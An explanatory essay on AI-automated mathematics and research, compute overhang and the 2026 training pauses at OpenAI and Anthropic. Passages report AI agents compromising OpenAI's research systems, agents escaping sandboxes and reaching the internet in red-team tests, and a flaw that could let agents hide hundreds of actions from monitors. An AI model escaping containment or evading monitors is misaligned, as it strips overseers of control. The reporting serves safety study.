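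On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts by the same unreleased model, with full or partial answers to 372 groups of problems. OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of OpenAI's chatbot.

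OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also corrected 14 other manuscripts.

About 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious, among the proofs not checked in Lean.

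Other checks support that caution. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a test of OSVerify, an AI tool for checking proofs, on eleven OpenAI preprints about central problems. The tool found a significant mistake in each, and human experts confirmed them all. The preprints' main conclusions survived revision, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). The same notes describe a proof that OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro drafted and then repaired. Three further AI reviews found no errors in the repaired version, but OSVerify found one that invalidated the proof.

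Lean removes most of this doubt, but somebody still has to check what the computer has proved. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof with its Lean version and finds that their arguments differ at several points. Anders Hansen, who led the comparison, thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

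In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude and published only the Lean files. Eisenstadt and Metz reported in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Sutherland had run the files successfully and knew of at least three other people who had. A successful run shows that the argument proves the statement at the top of the file, but people must still confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis.

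### Whether the machines posed any problems

Mathematicians usually use "formalisation" more narrowly than Sevilla and Moreno did, to mean translating a statement that people already understand into code. Even this is easy to get wrong. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translated the main theorems of 50 papers by hand and reviewed the translations. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of them, and missing assumptions in seven of the original papers. So AI systems can already criticise a precise statement when they have a clear meaning to compare it with.

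Turning a vague idea into a precise one is a different task from answering a precise question. Most of the famous results answer questions that people had stated exactly, sometimes more than a century earlier. Some of the October problems may be exceptions. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect the model posed them itself, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer a magazine's question about this. Even if the mathematicians are right, the model was asking new questions in a language that was already precise.

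The other possible exception is OpenAI's claim about Yang–Mills theory. Physicists have used the theory for decades to describe forces between particles, but without a rigorous mathematical construction, which OpenAI says its model has now supplied. That would come closer to formalisation than anything else the company has announced, although mathematicians had already listed the properties the construction must have. A committee of physicists is keeping the 1,147-page proof private until it is convinced the proof is correct.

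| Work | Was the problem already precise? | What the AI systems supplied | New formalisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten safety faults (Chen and colleagues) | Yes, as benchmark scores | Training methods | No |
| Two open research questions (Kirgis and colleagues) | Partly | Experiments, code and weak papers | No |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI) | Yes, in the best-known cases | Proofs and partial results | None confirmed |
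| Yang–Mills theory (OpenAI) | Mostly | A claimed construction | Possibly, but unconfirmed |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | Yes, since 1859 | Crucial steps of the proof | No |

A correct proof may also bring little understanding at first. Alpöge said that a written version of his proof ran to more than 250,000 machine-generated pages, and that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians may soon have many proven results that they don't yet understand. This resembles an insight overhang, but people would have to do much of the work of turning those results into insight.

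### Why success on a score is weak evidence

A reliable score lets an agent turn many attempts into one good result. If each attempt has a 2% chance of being a real solution, 150 attempts have about a 95% chance of including at least one, and the score will identify it. If a reader judges the attempts instead, and accepts every real solution but also a tenth of the false ones, the reader will on average accept about 18 attempts, of which only three are real. Ten times as much computing would produce ten times as many of both, so the proportion would stay the same.

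There is no reliable test for a proposed definition of safe behaviour. Cryptographers could judge Goldwasser and Micali's definition of secure encryption by what they built on it over many years. Researchers might be able to partly test a definition of safety sooner, for example by checking whether it correctly classifies cases that everyone agrees about. But people will want to use it on systems and situations that nobody has seen.

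Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automation could make such judgements harder. If developers train agents to win human approval, the errors that remain will tend to be ones people miss.

Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how people combine evidence. Suppose ten experiments indicate that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If the experiments are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be as high as 10%. Agents that share the same weights and training are more likely than people to share assumptions.

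These arguments leave open the possibility that AI systems can pose good problems. An agent would make progress towards that if it noticed an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour and designed a test that predicted it in later models. Chen and colleagues suggest building tools for this. Their current agents have nothing to improve when a failure has no benchmark.

### How much capability research gains

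The same compute can also run agents that make AI more capable. The evidence that agents can do this research is stronger than for safety research, because its results can usually be scored. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production software.

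AI can write a large share of the code without speeding up research by the same amount. Benzinga also reports that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster but did not yet believe the pace had doubled. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, had made a higher estimate in July. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024, and he calculated from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what each researcher got done. Others at METR dispute his assumptions.

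The speedup from faster coding depends on how much of a researcher's time coding takes. If coding takes half of the time and becomes eight times faster, the whole job takes 56% as long, a speedup of about 1.8 times. If coding takes three-quarters of the time, the speedup is about 2.9 times. The slowest remaining step then limits further gains, and The Decoder reports that at Anthropic this step is already people checking code.

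The supply of chips may be another limit. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing, which measures how well one can replace the other. In one model, labour easily replaces computing, so more AI researchers could keep speeding up progress with the same chips. In another, which assumes that researchers must experiment on systems as large as the leading ones, the elasticity is close to zero, so ten times as many researchers would achieve almost nothing extra without more chips. The data are too limited to settle which model is right.

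Automated researchers need computing power both to run and to do experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore treats the two uses separately, and either could become the bottleneck.

### When safety would gain more

Suppose a company runs 1,000 automated researchers, 50 of them on safety. With ten times the computing power, it could run 500 on safety and 9,500 on capability. Both kinds of research would have grown tenfold, so safety would not have gained on capability. It would gain if the company gave it a larger share of the computing power, or if each unit of computing did more for safety than for capability.

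The second possibility is more plausible if capability research needs very large experiments and safety research does not. Chen and colleagues' agents needed only half an hour on one chip for each attempt, and theoretical work may need no experiments. In that case, cheap research labour would speed up safety work while capability researchers waited for chips.

Chen and colleagues are less optimistic about harder problems. Some failures may appear only when an AI system works on a task for days, and researchers may need many long runs to observe them. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is quicker.

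People would also need to recognise good safety research as reliably as they recognise a more capable model, and the results of that research would have to keep working on the next, stronger system. Chen and colleagues provide a little evidence on the second condition. They had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, using about 2,400 training examples. The corrected model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. The audit covered only ten faults, and nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

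## Pausing AI training while hardware keeps improving

More computing power speeds up research on both AI capabilities and safety. Some people therefore propose pausing the training of more powerful AI systems while safety research continues. Opponents often reply that a pause would create a compute overhang. They argue that engineers would keep improving chips and companies would keep buying them, so AI would advance very quickly once training resumed.

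### The objection to a pause

Opponents of a pause reason like this:

1. A government forbids training runs above a certain size, and companies obey.
2. Chips get cheaper and data centres keep growing, because companies still need chips to run the models they already have.
3. Researchers keep improving their training methods in experiments small enough to be legal.
4. The ban ends suddenly. It might expire, a court might strike it down, or the government might drop it for fear of a foreign rival.
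5. Companies quickly train a model far larger than any before it.

Such a jump would be dangerous because nobody would have studied the models in between. A fault that might have shown up in a slightly stronger model, where it would have done little damage, would first show up in a much stronger one. The company would also have enough chips to run many copies. A reader of Stein-Perlman's 2023 AI Impacts post *Cruxes for overhang* estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips but needed only about eight to run it.

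### A two-year pause in numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power a company can afford for its largest training run grows fourfold a year. After a two-year pause, it can afford a run 4 × 4 = 16 times larger than its last one. Suppose also that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year.

| What happens during the two years | Jump in computing at the end | Jump counting better algorithms |
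|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases and algorithm research continue | 16 times | 144 times |
| Chip purchases slow, so affordable computing only doubles each year | 4 times | 36 times |
| Chip purchases continue, but algorithm research stops | 16 times | 16 times |
| Training continues under a cap that doubles each year | 4 times | 4 times |

The cap produces a smaller jump because companies keep training. By the end of the second year, they have used the latest algorithms to train a model with four times the original amount of computing, and they can afford sixteen times. If a regulator then raised the cap fourfold every six months, it would catch up with what companies can afford after one more year, without any larger jump. Stein-Perlman recommended a gradually rising cap of this kind, or safety audits of training runs, over a cap that simply ends.

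Governments can enforce a cap on computing more easily than a ban on ideas. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that large clusters of chips are easy to detect and measure, and that few companies make the chips. It also lists progress in algorithms and hardware among the limits of such controls. In the table, algorithms alone account for a ninefold gain in two years. The gain would probably be smaller during a pause, if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the best new algorithms show their advantage only at large scale.

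*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a forum post, separates two conclusions that the objection can support. The stronger is that a pause does more harm than good, and the weaker is that it does less good than its supporters hope. Suppose AI becomes dangerous when a training run reaches four times the size of today's largest. Without a pause, companies reach that size in a year. With a two-year pause, they reach it in two years, but their first new run could be sixteen times today's largest, far past the danger point. The pause delays the danger by a year but loses the gradual approach to it, so anyone who says the pause does net harm has to show that the gradual approach is worth more than the year.

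Supporters of a pause also say they never proposed only a pause. Another forum post, *AI pause will likely backfire*, drew the reply that a pause is a stop-gap while governments start monitoring computing power and make clear that existing laws apply to AI. The post's writer thought a global pause very unlikely.

### Whether companies would catch up

The table assumes that when a pause ends, a company can go straight to the largest run it can afford. Stein-Perlman compared this with the opposite assumption, that progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause delays everything by two years. He expected the truth to lie between the two, and asked how much weaker a model of GPT-4's size would have been if it had been trained in 2018.

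Companies learn to do large training runs by doing slightly smaller ones. They pay for each new model partly with the money they earn from the last one, and successful models attract staff, investors and useful data. A pause interrupts all of this, so Stein-Perlman thought complete catch-up less realistic than the simple picture suggests.

Spending matters more than the price of chips. If chips improved 1.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, and budgets stayed the same through a two-year pause, cheaper chips would allow a training run only 2.25 times larger. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* calculated a 64-fold gain after three years by assuming three new generations of Nvidia chips, each four times better than the last. At Epoch AI's rate, the three-year gain would be about 3.4-fold.

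### Altman's case for an early start

In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used compute overhang to argue for reaching AGI early. His OpenAI essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, compared short and long waits for AGI, and slow and fast "takeoffs" from the first AGI to much more powerful successors. He thought a short wait and a slow takeoff were the safest combination, partly because an early AGI would leave "less of a compute overhang", according to a forum copy of the essay, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*.

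This advice applies Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning about scarce hardware. Altman added that a gradual transition would give people and governments time to adapt. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that OpenAI later described AGI as a series of steady improvements.

The argument for racing ahead because of hardware overhang requires hardware to stay scarce until AGI arrives, and OpenAI has since worked to make it plentiful. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's If Anyone Builds It website, says Altman's rush to build computing hardware showed that the argument was a hollow excuse.

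The argument could be sound whatever Altman's motives were. But the more chips the world has when AGI arrives, the more copies of it its developers can run. A defender could reply that the extra chips also bring AGI forward, and that chips already serving customers are not a surplus, though their owners can quickly switch them to a new system. Altman's essay did suggest a measure that would have helped, an agreement among the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increase the computing used for new models.

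### Pauses in other technologies

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger examined several hundred graphs of technological progress. He looked for cases where an outside cause, such as a war or a ban, paused steady growth, and rapid growth then returned the technology to its old trend. He found no good example.

The closest match to an overhang was the land speed record. Nobody set a new record between 1939 and 1947, and there was little further progress until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed the jet engine for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, but they did not quite return to the old trend and soon stopped rising again. Heninger noted that few people spent much money on the record. If it had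 mattered more, someone might have put a jet engine in a car sooner.

Optical cables matched the predicted curve better, but the delay had a technical cause. Most generations of cable needed one major design change, and the fourth needed three at once. The United States ended its ban on alcohol in 1933, but Heninger could find no reliable figures for production costs before and after the ban. People drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in cost.

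In the comments on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, a copy of the post, readers also discussed the navies of the 1920s and 1930s. Heninger accepted that the American navy might show something similar. But the other great powers' navies did not, and he thought the size of a navy depended mainly on international politics.

He offered three explanations for the lack of examples:

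- Temporary bans tend to last, or to leave restrictions behind. In 1974 American scientists suspended experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They ended the suspension a year later but replaced it with strict guidelines.
- A ban discourages investors, and after a few years also the students and researchers who would have entered the field.
- A ban on a major buyer of some input slows progress in the input. Makers of racing cars buy hardly any jet engines, but AI developers buy a large share of the most advanced chips.

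A reader of the AI Impacts blog pointed out a weakness in this comparison. Many technologies may have no overhang because they are limited by research on the technology itself. If AI is limited by computing power, cheaper chips would remove that limit during a pause.

Heninger's point about demand for chips may also be weaker now than in 2023. Companies now earn a lot of money from running existing models, and a ban on larger training runs would not restrict that business.

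### The shortage of chips in 2026

Steve Newman's *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) describes the AI boom as the release of an overhang. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, factories already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips. Huge amounts of text were already digital, and most office work took place on computers. The world's AI computing power has since grown about a thousandfold.

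Newman estimates that total AI computing power now doubles every seven months, so it would grow about 11-fold during a two-year pause. Even so, demand is growing faster than supply, mainly because AI agents can work for hours on a single request. Rents for four-year-old chips, which had been falling, have risen sharply. Albergotti (2026) reported in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that several leading laboratories feared they had bought too little computing power. Newman thinks the overhang may run out over the next few years, as AI takes up most of the world's capacity to make advanced chips.

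*Against "argument from overhang risk"* took a chip shortage in 2023 as strong evidence that no sharp jump would follow a pause. The commenter who calculated the 64-fold gain drew the opposite conclusion, reasoning that a pause would relieve the shortage by letting chips accumulate.

A shortage shows that companies have few idle chips today. It is weaker evidence of what they could do after two years, because they could move chips from serving customers to training. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at about 20 million H100 chips' worth, and the leading laboratories could still take a larger share of it.

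### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Two leading companies stopped some of their work in 2026. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research systems, part of the incident that also reached Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI shut down a service that its training depended on. It also stopped its leading models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided case by case which work could resume.

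In August the company said it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and in September it stopped again after a research model got limited internet access through a configuration error. Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. The table's last column applies the illustrative fourfold yearly growth to each.

| Company | Length | What stopped | Growth in affordable computing meanwhile |
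|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Two weeks | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | About 5% |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | 11 days | Reinforcement learning and internal use of the most capable models | About 4% |
| Anthropic, from November | At least six weeks | Pretraining of the next leading model | At least 17% |

These pauses were too short to test the overhang objection, since hardly any hardware accumulated. Other work also continued. During and after the two-week pause, OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold but did smaller ones to check its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged that the company was continuing smaller-scale research,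 which would make up some, but by no means all, of the delay.

OpenAI spent the time mainly on security. It isolated untrusted code more strictly and extended a monitoring system that inspects a model's internal activity at every token. The system adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. In the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to a company statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, but found no easy way to do so undetected by the monitors.

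OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes.

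Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It began training sensitive models on isolated clusters to make them harder to steal. Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

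Little is known about how much either company caught up afterwards. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but that does not show whether its research later progressed faster than usual. Anthropic's delay had not ended by early December.

Outsiders would also find the pause hard to measure. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that only Anthropic knew the original starting date and decides when its safety work is good enough. The company had already told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. Its products still appeared on schedule, including two new models on 9 November.

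Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% on the day of the announcement, which is slight evidence against Heninger's suggestion that pauses drive investors away. But funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock at the day's close, and investors may react very differently to a long ban than to a six-week delay.

### Calls to pace development

The companies' pauses came amid wider calls to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development. They did not ask for a pause. One signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a planned slowdown to a panicked one.

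In September Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. New products kept coming, and International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists several from the first days of October. An agreement among the companies to slow down could also be illegal, because US competition law might treat it as a deal between rivals to restrict output, as the law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements*.

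In his November essay, Amodei therefore called for legislation. One option he described was to limit the computing power that companies use to improve capabilities, but he preferred to block the training or release of models that reach certain capabilities without adequate safety measures. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, which regulators or companies would raise in steps as safety methods improved.

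A cap on computing gets looser every time researchers find a better algorithm, a problem in the table above that a cap on capability avoids. However, somebody has to measure capability, and METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed more than twentyfold. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate it differently.

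### Whether theory can advance during a pause

The value of a pause depends on what researchers can learn before it ends. Suppose safe design needs four more years of theoretical work, and AI becomes dangerous at sixteen times the computing used in today's largest training run. If the computing companies can afford grows fourfold a year, they reach that size in two years, when the theory is half finished.

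If companies catch up completely after a two-year pause, they still reach the capability level that requires the theory two years from now. If progress instead resumes at its old rate, they reach it after four years, just as the theory is ready. A pause that lasts until the theory is finished works in either case. But with complete catch-up, the first new training run could use 256 times as much compute as today's largest, so the theory would have to hold for a much more powerful system than anyone had studied.

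Yudkowsky and Soares think that racing ahead to avoid an overhang would be suicidal, because nobody is close to knowing how to make an AI reliably care about what its designers want, and training stronger systems sooner does not solve that problem. They also doubt that racing would prevent a sudden jump in capability. Even an AI that needed a large share of the world's computers might be clever enough to invent better algorithms and chips, and soon there would be thousands of faster AIs.

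In his essay, Altman took the opposite view of research, writing that "our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models." If so, a pause would slow safety research as well. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, Amodei thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models could not yet act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception. He now thinks that existing systems provide much more evidence, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to improve alignment.

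The history of interpretability partly supports him. Researchers still understand so little about current language models that studying them could fill a long pause. It is less clear that this work would produce a theory that holds for stronger systems, and some faults may not appear until those systems exist.

Under a small rule that Anthropic has adopted, its staff may use a new leading model for safety and security research, but not for capabilities research, during the first 14 days after training. Amodei wants a law that would make every developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to improve later ones. Such a rule lets people study the newest system before it is used to build the next, which answers part of Altman's objection. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work.
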